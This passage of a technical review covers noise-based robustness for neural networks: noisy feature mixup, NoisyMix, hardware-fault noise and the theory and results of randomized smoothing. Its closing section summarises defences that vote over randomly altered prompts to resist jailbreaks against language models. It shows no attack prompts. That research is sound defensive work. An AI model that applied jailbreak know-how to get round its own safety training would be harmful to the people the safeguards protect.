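Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combine this kind of noise with mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a ship, for example, gets a label that is half "cat" and half "ship". Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a layer $k$ at random from a list of eligible layers, which may include the input.
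2. Run two batches of training images through the network as far as that layer, giving features $g_k(x)$ and $g_k(x')$.
3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and use it to average both the features and the labels.
4. Multiply each mixed feature by a random number close to 1, then add another random number.
5. Run the result through the rest of the network.
6. Compute the loss against the mixed label and update all the weights, including those before layer $k$.

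Steps 3 and 4 produce the features

$$\tilde g = (1 + \sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi^{\text{mult}}) \odot \left(\lambda\, g_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x')\right) + \sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi^{\text{add}}$$

and the label $\lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, and $\xi^{\text{mult}}$ and $\xi^{\text{add}}$ are independent noise draws. The main experiments use $\sigma_{\text{mult}} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{add}} = 0.4$.

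Suppose a cat has features $(1, 0)$, a ship has features $(0, 2)$, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The mixed features are $(0.75, 0.5)$, and the label is 75% cat and 25% ship. Let the multiplicative noise level be 0.2 and the additive level 0.4. A multiplicative draw of $(1, -0.5)$ then gives a factor of $(1.2, 0.9)$, which changes the features to $(0.9, 0.45)$. An additive draw of $(-0.5, 0.25)$ gives a shift of $(-0.2, 0.1)$, which changes them to $(0.7, 0.55)$. The label stays the same. Without noise, every mixture of these two examples would lie on the straight line between them, but the noise spreads the training points around that line.

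Lim and colleagues say that adding the noise before mixing would give the same result, which is true only if both examples receive the same noise draw. With separate draws and a mixing weight of 0.75, the additive noise would partly cancel and its standard deviation would fall by about a fifth.

Several older methods are special cases:

| Mixing weight | Layers | Noise | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
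| Random | Input only | None | Mixup |
| Random | Input and hidden | None | Manifold mixup |
| Random | Input only | Yes | Noisy mixup |
| Always 1 | Any | Yes | Plain noise injection |
| Random | Input and hidden | Yes | Noisy feature mixup |

A parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the method mixes. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$ most weights are close to 0 or 1, so most training points resemble one of the two originals.

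### What the noise adds to the loss

The first theorem in *Noisy Feature Mixup* works out the penalties that this procedure implies. Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to class 1 for training image $i$. Lim and colleagues multiply $1-\lambda$ and both noise levels by a small number $\tau$, then expand the loss to second order in $\tau$. If the additive noise has independent entries with variance one, its contribution at layer $k$ is

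$$\frac{\tau^2\sigma_{\text{add}}^2}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla_k f(x_i)\|^2 + (p_i - y_i)\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_k^2 f(x_i))\right]$$

where $f$ is the logit for class 1, and $\nabla_k$ and $\nabla_k^2$ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the features at layer $k$.

The first part penalises slope. The second depends on curvature and can have either sign. For an image of class 1, $p_i - y_i$ is negative, so the loss falls if the logit curves upwards and is higher on average around the image than at the image itself. Training therefore doesn't always make the second derivatives small, although Lim and colleagues interpret the term that way. In a ReLU network, the second part is zero wherever no unit switches on or off.

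Multiplicative noise has a similar effect, but it weights each slope in proportion to the size of its feature, so a feature with value zero adds no penalty.

Mixing adds its own terms, which penalise slopes in the directions in which training examples differ from each other, while additive noise penalises slopes in every direction. An attacker can also perturb inputs in other directions than those, which is a reasonable argument for using both mixing and noise.

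At this order, the penalties from mixing and noise add up, and no term contains both the mixing weight and the noise level. Lim and colleagues describe the noise as amplifying the effect of mixing, but the theorem doesn't explain any gain beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

### The link to adversarial training

The second theorem is about attacks. Under several assumptions, it gives

$$L^{\text{NFM}} \;\geq\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \leq r_i} L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i) + L^{\text{reg}} + \tau^2\phi(\tau)$$

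where $L^{\text{NFM}}$ is the loss of noisy feature mixup, $L^{\text{reg}}$ is a penalty on slope, and $\phi(\tau)$ goes to zero with $\tau$. The first term on the right is the loss that adversarial training minimises, for an attacker who may move image $i$ by a distance $r_i$. Reducing the loss of noisy feature mixup would therefore also hold down the adversarial loss, with no need to generate adversarial examples.

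How much this is worth depends on $r_i$. The noise doesn't affect it directly, because the noise levels appear only in $L^{\text{reg}}$. The formula for $r_i$ in the paper is complicated, but under the theorem's own assumptions it implies a simple limit:

$$r_i \;\leq\; \tau\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier, the fraction at the end is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The proof treats each mixed pair as one example that keeps its label and moves towards another. At $\alpha = 1$ it moves a third of the way on average, so the theorem covers attacks that go at most a third of the way to the boundary, or less far when $\tau$ is small. If an image is 0.01 from the boundary, $r_i$ is at most about 0.003. Such attacks can't change a linear classifier's prediction, however it was trained. Lowering the loss may still push the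 boundary outwards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular distance.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It requires the network to be locally linear, with $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top}x$ and zero second derivatives. ReLU networks have zero second derivatives at almost every image, but they satisfy the equation only if they have no constant terms. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, x-1)$ outputs 1 at $x=2$, while its slope times its input is 2. Residual networks normally have such constants in their normalisation layers.

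The proof also assumes that the features at every eligible layer average to zero over the training set. Centring the images achieves this at the input, but the outputs of ReLU units are never negative, so their average can't be zero unless the units output zero for every training example.

The network must also classify every training image correctly, because otherwise one of the mixing terms could become negative and invalidate the bound. This is often realistic for CIFAR-10 but less so for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Even when this condition holds, the bound covers only the training images.

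The experiments differ most from the theory in the size of the noise. The expansion holds when $\tau$ is small, but additive noise of 0.4 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 22. Lim and colleagues found that their second-order formula matched the true loss well, but they checked this on a two-layer network and a two-dimensional toy dataset.

A further theorem, in the supplement, does give the noise level a central role. It limits how far an attack can shift the distribution of a noisy network's outputs, and in the simplest case the limit shrinks as the noise grows. But the theorem assumes that the network still adds noise at test time, so it doesn't apply to the deterministic network that the method produces.

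Mixing may not work by teaching the network to behave linearly between examples, which is the usual explanation. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, tested this explanation by mixing labels with different weights from the images. In one version the image weight was fixed at 0.7 and the label weight at 0.8, and in another the two weights were independent random numbers. On CIFAR-10, these versions improved accuracy about as much as ordinary mixup, and sometimes more. Zou and colleagues propose instead that mixing helps a network, mostly early in training, to learn features that appear in few training images. Their experiment measured clean accuracy, so the linear explanation could still hold for robustness.

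### Accuracy on noisy images

The main results are for random noise. White noise adds a Gaussian value to each colour value, and salt-and-pepper noise sets a share of the pixels to the minimum or maximum. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a wider version on CIFAR-100, with five runs of each method:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | White noise 0.3 | Salt and pepper 0.1 | CIFAR-100 clean | White noise 0.3 | Salt and pepper 0.1 |
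|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 76.9% | 23.5% | 15.1% |
| Noise alone | 94.4% | 71.2% | 64.9% | 76.1% | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 95.6% | 71.8% | 55.2% | 80.3% | 33.4% | 16.2% |
| Manifold mixup | 95.7% | 67.6% | 57.6% | 79.7% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Noisy feature mixup | 95.4% | 83.0% | 73.3% | 80.9% | 55.3% | 34.4% |

On CIFAR-10, noisy feature mixup beat noise alone by 11.8 percentage points under white noise and by 1.0 point on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its lead under white noise was 17.7 points.

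About half of the CIFAR-100 lead disappears with a better control. In the paper's ablation, a network trained with the same noise levels as noisy feature mixup, but no mixing, scored 78.1% on clean images and 46.6% under the strongest white noise. That leaves a lead of 8.7 points. (The ablation labels its strongest white noise 0.5, not 0.3, but the accuracies it shares with the main table are nearly all identical. The labels match those for ImageNet, so they are probably a copying error.)

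The same ablation suggests that noise and mixing do help each other. Compared with ordinary training, noise alone added 23.1 points under the strongest white noise, and manifold mixup alone added 0.3. Together they added 31.8, about 8 points more than the sum of their separate gains. The second-order theory doesn't explain this difference.

The noisy mixup row in the CIFAR-10 results is wrong. It gives a clean accuracy of 78.9%, almost 16 points below ordinary training, and all seven of its figures match those for noisy mixup on CIFAR-100. The same figures appear in the CIFAR-100 ablation, so they evidently belong to that dataset. The version published at ICLR, *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2022), has the same error, so there is no usable CIFAR-10 result for noisy mixup on the ResNet-18.

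One table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer, although its caption wrongly describes a residual network on CIFAR-100. At $\alpha = 0.1$, noisy feature mixup scored 91.4% on clean images and 84.8% under white noise of 0.3. Noisy mixup scored 90.9% and 80.2%, and ordinary training 91.3% and 56.7%. Noisy mixup therefore achieved most of the gain without mixing or adding noise in the hidden layers. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup scored 46.7% under the strongest white noise, practically the same as training with noise but no mixing. Mixing only at the input seems to add little to the benefit of noise.

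The gains on ImageNet are smaller. With a ResNet-50, Lim and colleagues report accuracy on clean images of 77.0% for noisy feature mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, 76.7% for manifold mixup and 76.0% for ordinary training. Under white noise of 0.5, the figures were 60.1%, 57.5% and 50.1% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with noise alone, so the ImageNet results can't show how much the mixing adds.

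Training with more noise makes the network more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images. Doubling both noise levels on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy under the strongest white noise from 55.3% to 66.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.9% to 80.3%. But a network trained on Gaussian noise has an advantage in all these tests. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which is new to the network, is fairly similar to Gaussian noise because it also affects each pixel independently.

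### Accuracy under attack

Lim and colleagues also attacked the networks with seven steps of PGD. Networks trained with noisy feature mixup resisted the attack better than ordinarily trained ones on both CIFAR datasets, whereas mixup and manifold mixup did not help substantially. This supports the idea that training with noise can produce weights that are somewhat harder to attack. However, seven steps is a short attack, and the limits on perturbation size went up only to about 0.15. If these are Euclidean limits, as in the paper's adversarial training, they are less than a third of the common limit of 0.5.

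Adversarial training did better against PGD, even with very weak training attacks. The paper describes these attacks as having Euclidean limits between 0.001 and 0.01, at most a fiftieth of the common limit. (Even if 0.01 were a maximum-norm limit, it would be only about a third of the common 8/255.) The network trained at 0.01 was the most robust and lost about half a percentage point of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. The networks trained with noisy feature mixup were less robust but 1 to 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. With a high noise level, they also did better on salt-and-pepper noise.

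Lim and colleagues therefore suggest that adversarial training may be better when attacks are the main concern. They recommend their own method because it adds little computation and has little effect on clean accuracy. Their assessment is fair and agrees with what Rusak and colleagues found for plain Gaussian noise on ImageNet.

### NoisyMix and natural corruptions

The follow-up, *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on corruptions and adds two components to noisy feature mixup. The first is AugMix, an existing method that applies random operations such as rotation, shearing and reducing the number of colours, then blends the results with the original image. The second is a stability loss that penalises the network when its predictions for the original and altered images differ.

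The stability loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It is zero when the predictions agree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on the altered version, with "ship" as the only other class, the divergence is about 0.10. Both versions receive the same mixing weight and noise draw, so the loss measures only the effect of the alteration. The trained network also uses no noise here.

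These are the main results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains drawings, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The FGSM attack has a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Training method | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions | ImageNet-R | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 36.2% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial | 63.9% | 32.1% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
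| Manifold mixup | 76.7% | 43.9% | 46.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.5% | 41.0% | 9.9% |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 29.6% |

NoisyMix beat AugMix by 4.0 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.9 points when the noise corruptions are excluded. Its lead on ImageNet-R is more impressive, because those images don't contain added noise. NoisyMix also gave steadier predictions on ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences of slightly changing images. Its rate of changed predictions, relative to the early network AlexNet, was 28.5%, compared with 37.6% for AugMix.

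The FGSM column is not good evidence that noise helps. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and uses no noise, scored higher than NoisyMix. Erichson and colleagues themselves call these one-step adversarial examples weak.

In their most useful experiment for this question, they removed the components one at a time. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version. "Stability" here includes both AugMix and the stability loss.

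| Other components | CIFAR-100-C without noise | CIFAR-100-C with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 49.5% | +2.1 |
| Feature mixing | 53.2% | 58.7% | +5.5 |
| Stability | 66.9% | 66.7% | −0.2 |
| Stability and feature mixing | 69.3% | 71.9% | +2.6 |

Noise helped most when combined with feature mixing, and did not help a network that had only the stability components. In the full method, noise raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3%. AugMix alone, without the stability loss, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.6 points, so the image operations matter far more than the noise.

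CIFAR-100-C includes noise corruptions, which may account for some of the 2.6 points. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. The NoisyMix network beat the AugMix one by 6.4 points on noise corruptions but by only 0.3 points on all the others.

### Hardware faults as training noise

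In *Faults That Fortify* (August 2026), Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues tried adding noise without extra code by lowering the supply voltage of a graphics processor during training. At a lower voltage, transistors switch more slowly, so some calculations don't finish before the next clock tick, which leaves small random errors in the results. After training, they returned the processor to its normal voltage, so the finished network ran without faults and gave the same output every time.

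In a test that repeated a multiplication a billion times, nearly all the errors were in the part of each number that holds its fine precision. Few were in the exponent, where a single wrong bit can change a value enormously. The errors affect every operation of training, including calculating the gradients and updating the weights.

In a sensible design, Omidi and colleagues ran ordinary and adversarial training at both normal and reduced voltage, with the same random seeds and initial weights. They trained three small networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. With both kinds of training, the networks trained at reduced voltage were more accurate under attack. The improvement was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, perhaps because its many layers absorb small errors.

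They report power savings of 38.8% for LeNet and MobileNetV3 and 33.9% for VGG-6. Dynamic power varies with the square of the voltage, and that rule alone would give savings of 38.9% and 34.1%. These figures are so close to the reported ones that the savings may have been calculated rather than measured.

The robustness result is harder to explain. The faults are so small that a trained network is almost equally accurate at either voltage. The kind of penalty Bishop and Camuto describe grows with the square of the noise, so noise a thousand times smaller has an effect a million times smaller. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the errors add up over millions of operations and lead training towards flatter solutions, but they didn't test this.

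Chance is another possible explanation. Tiny arithmetic differences can give two training runs quite different weights even when they start from the same seed, so matching the seeds doesn't isolate the effect of the voltage. Separating that effect from chance would take many runs at each voltage, and the paper doesn't report how much its results vary between runs. Omidi and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

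## Randomized smoothing, where the noise comes with a proof

The robust accuracies in the previous sections are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them, whereas randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, takes a vote over many noise draws, and uses the size of the majority to prove that no change to the input below a certain length can alter the result. The proof holds against any attack, including one that averages over the noise. This is the best argument for keeping noise at test time, since the extra passes provide a guarantee as well as a prediction.

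The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can be certified too. Papers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

### A guarantee from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first such guarantee for networks large enough for ImageNet. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that its output reveals little about any single record. They treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A noisy computation $A$ is differentially private if, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ within a chosen distance and any set $S$ of outputs,

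$$P(A(x)\in S) \leq e^{\epsilon}\,P(A(x')\in S) + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are small numbers that depend on the amount of noise. The same inequality holds for the average class scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If the top class has an average score of $s_A$, an attack can push it down to $(s_A-\beta)/e^{\epsilon}$ at worst. It can raise a rival's score from $s_B$ to at most $e^{\epsilon}s_B+\beta$. The prediction is therefore safe if

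$$s_A > e^{2\epsilon}s_B + (1+e^{\epsilon})\beta$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a runner-up at 0.1, the top class needs a score of about 0.78.

This guarantee is correct but looser than necessary. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual differential-privacy formula for Gaussian noise certifies a radius of at most about 0.20, although the same noise supports a radius more than three times as large.

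### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can justify. They start from any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P(f(x+\xi)=c), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change of Euclidean length below

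$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability $p$. For $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$ these values are 1.28 and −1.28, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a radius of $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The formula comes from the worst case for the defender. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and changing the image moves the whole cloud without altering its shape. If 90% of the original cloud lies in the top class, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with the other 10% beyond it. That boundary is 0.64 from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards it leaves 75% of the cloud in the top class, and moving it the full 0.64 leaves half. Any other arrangement with the same 90% would leave at least as much of the cloud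 in the top class after the same move.

This argument depends only on the noise along the attacker's direction, which has standard deviation $\sigma$ regardless of the number of pixels. The full noise vector is much longer. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.5$, its length is typically about 28, over forty times the certified radius.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size or design. It is also tight, because for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same vote at $x$ but a different smoothed prediction after the change. For a linear classifier, $R$ equals the true distance to the boundary. A real network may be robust beyond $R$, but that can't be proved from the vote alone.

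The theorem also does not guarantee a large majority. An ordinary network classifies very noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs on images with the same Gaussian noise added.

### What a finite number of draws can prove

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the network and note the most common class.
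2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that class wins.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and set $p_B = 1-p_A$.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the top class wins exactly 90% of the draws in the second step. The number of draws then determines how much of the 0.64 survives:

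| Draws | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.5% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 89.0% | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 |

Even a unanimous vote has a limit. If all $n$ draws agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, which caps the radius at about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 draws and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000. (The main ImageNet table in the paper lists noise of 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2.0. This must be a mistake, since the cap there is 1.9.)

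Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation, because the defender only has to establish which class is ahead. With 100 draws on ImageNet, it took 0.15 seconds per image. The procedure abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate. With noise of 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier would still be right, but the defender couldn't confirm it. The only randomness comes from estimating the vote with random draws, and one variant of smoothing removes it by fixing the noise in advance.

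### Noise inside the network

The proof requires the attacker's change to shift the noise distribution by a known distance without changing its shape. Gaussian noise on the input meets both conditions. If the noise enters at a later layer, the earlier layers transform the change first, so a change of 0.1 in the image might move the features by 0.01 or by 10. In the noisy residual ensembles, the change also alters the amount of noise.

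Random self-ensembling comes closer to meeting the conditions than the theory in its paper suggests. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the input, and the theorem allows $f$ to be random, so the noise in the inner layers can count as part of $f$. If the top class received 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the certified radius would be about 0.26. The inner noise would affect the radius only by changing these vote shares.

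Lecuyer and colleagues allow noise after a later layer on two conditions. The layers before the noise must have a known sensitivity, meaning a limit on how far a given change in the image can move their output, and no connection may carry information around the noise layer. The noise must grow in proportion to the sensitivity.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, analyse the noisy network itself, with one draw per prediction and no vote. Let $\Delta$ be the furthest that an attack within its size limit can move the features just before the noise. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the distributions of the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images differ by at most

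$$\epsilon = \frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in Rényi divergence of order $\lambda$, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence at $\lambda=1$. The later layers can't increase this difference, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Only the layers before the noise need to be stable.

They then bound the accuracy that any attack can take away, on average over images and noise draws:

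$$\text{accuracy lost} \leq 1 - e^{-\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[e^{-H(x)}\right]$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the noisy predictions for image $x$. Suppose the noise is 0.5 at the input, the attack has length 0.25, and the network's predictions on every image split 90% to 10%. Then $\epsilon = 0.125$ at $\lambda=1$, and the bound allows a loss of 36 percentage points. With no attack at all it still allows 28 points, although the true loss is zero. So the result does extend to noise in hidden layers, but it is loose, and it doesn't certify individual predictions.

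### What the certificate costs

Large radii require large noise, which hides detail that the classifier needs. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed versions scored 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. Their best certified accuracies were 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of length 1.0 is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by about eight brightness levels each.

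The guarantee is much weaker under the usual limit on how much each colour value can change. Changing all $d$ values by $r$ gives a Euclidean length of $r\sqrt d$, so a Euclidean radius of $R$ guarantees only $R/\sqrt d$ per value. A radius of 0.64 corresponds to about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*). Certifying the customary 8/255 on ImageNet with the same 90% vote would take noise of about 9.5 on colour values that run from 0 to 1.

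A different noise distribution won't fix this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any distribution that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier needs a variance that grows with the number of pixels, until the noise obscures the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is already close to the best in this respect among distributions that draw the noise for each value independently and identically.

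Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 averages every 16 pixels into one, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. If the noise a classifier can tolerate grew with $\sqrt d$, the per-pixel radius would stay constant as resolution rose. But their ImageNet experiments used noise of at most 1.0, far below the 9.5 in the example. Hong and colleagues instead give each pixel its own noise level, which stretches the certified region in the noisier directions, but the ordinary Euclidean radius still depends on the pixel with the least noise.

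Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. That paper trains a second network to predict the vote directly, then calibrates its radii on held-out images. Such calibration usually gives a guarantee over images like the held-out ones, which is weaker than a guarantee for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a locally linear model of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

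*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic certificates, objects to the computation that smoothing requires and to the 0.1% chance of a false certificate. It argues that this chance is unacceptable for security-critical uses and that reducing it would take many more draws. The second objection seems weak. In the example with 100,000 draws, cutting the chance to one in a million would shrink the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Even for a unanimous vote, doubling the number of draws would restore the radius.

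### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem allows any base classifier, so $f$ can include a denoiser. Denoised smoothing runs each noisy copy of the image through a denoiser and then through an ordinary classifier. Early versions with custom-built denoisers did poorly, certifying 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from training images at many different noise levels. Such a model expects an image in the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\xi$, where $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The defender finds the step at which

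$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, denoises it in one pass and classifies the result. The vote and the certificate work as before. Neither network needs retraining.

This approach certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best, and 54.3% at 1.0. Most of the improvement over earlier denoisers did not come from the classifier's extra training data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on that dataset certified 55.7% at 0.5, compared with 41.0% for the custom denoiser. Fine-tuning it on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8%, slightly above the 63.0% of a larger classifier that had extra data but no fine-tuning.

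Part of the advantage comes from training on many noise levels. A denoiser trained only on noise of 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with that noise, and a standard diffusion model gave 72.3%. One pass also worked better than the usual gradual denoising, which adds fresh noise at each step and tends to invent details. (A deterministic multi-step sampler did better still, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per draw.)

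The method does less well at large radii. Carlini and colleagues say it beats specially trained smoothed networks up to a radius of 2 on ImageNet, but their table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, their certified accuracy was 13.1%, against 23.4% for the earlier method. They suspect that the denoiser, given a very noisy image, fills in features of the wrong class.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to errors in the model's estimate of the noise. The denoised image equals the original plus $\sigma$ times that error, so larger noise produces images less like the classifier's training images. They search for the noise draws that mislead the classifier most, train it on those, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

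### The best certified results

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do without the separate denoiser. They train a network to produce similar internal features for copies of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images in a single pass.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of two certified radii, one for the choice of level and one for the class. Their proof, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, requires the level to stay constant only within that radius. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, up from 14.1.

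These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Draws | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 100,000 | 110 s |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 10,000 | 232 s, in a rerun with a smaller classifier |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 100,000 | 101 s |
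| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 10,000 | 6 s |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | 10,000 | – |

The times come from different processors. Sun and colleagues use one system for every radius, while the other rows use the best noise level for each radius.

The 2025 methods haven't overtaken the 2022 method at small radii. Lei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 points over it, but they compared against their own rerun, which used a smaller classifier. Against the original figures, their larger model is behind at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 and ahead by two or three points at 1.5 and 2.0. They tested 500 images, so the sampling error is about two points, and the gain at larger radii is much less clear than the gain in speed.

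Sun and colleagues measure their ImageNet gains against an earlier method that also varies the noise. In their tests, the diffusion method with noise fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at the first three radii, more than their system did. It certified none at a radius of 2.0, which is larger than 10,000 draws can certify at that noise level.

The highest figure at 1.5, which is not in the table, is the 53.0% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiffSmooth*. They used a diffusion model followed by a second, local round of smoothing. When Lei and colleagues reran the method with their smaller classifier, they got at most 28.2%. Given that gap, I would be cautious about ranking certified defences that use different base classifiers.

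### Voting over altered prompts

Randomized smoothing can also defend language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. SmoothLLM, which Robey (2025) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. It cut the success rates of two of the four attacks tested to nearly zero. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for images because it assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates instead decline gradually. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks, so a new kind of attack could invalidate the estimate. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) avoids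 SmoothLLM's assumption by voting over random subsets of the prompt's tokens, since a subset with no altered tokens gives the same vote as before. If a share $P$ of subsets contains no altered tokens, the winner needs a lead of more than $2(1-P)$ to guarantee the result. The paper's inequality requires only $1-2P$, which is too lenient because any lead would satisfy it at $P = 0.5$, even though the attacker could change half the votes. These defences can also require extra computation and make the model less useful. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), which adds noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, points out that most related defences need a second language model to judge responses or paraphrase prompts. *Guaranteed 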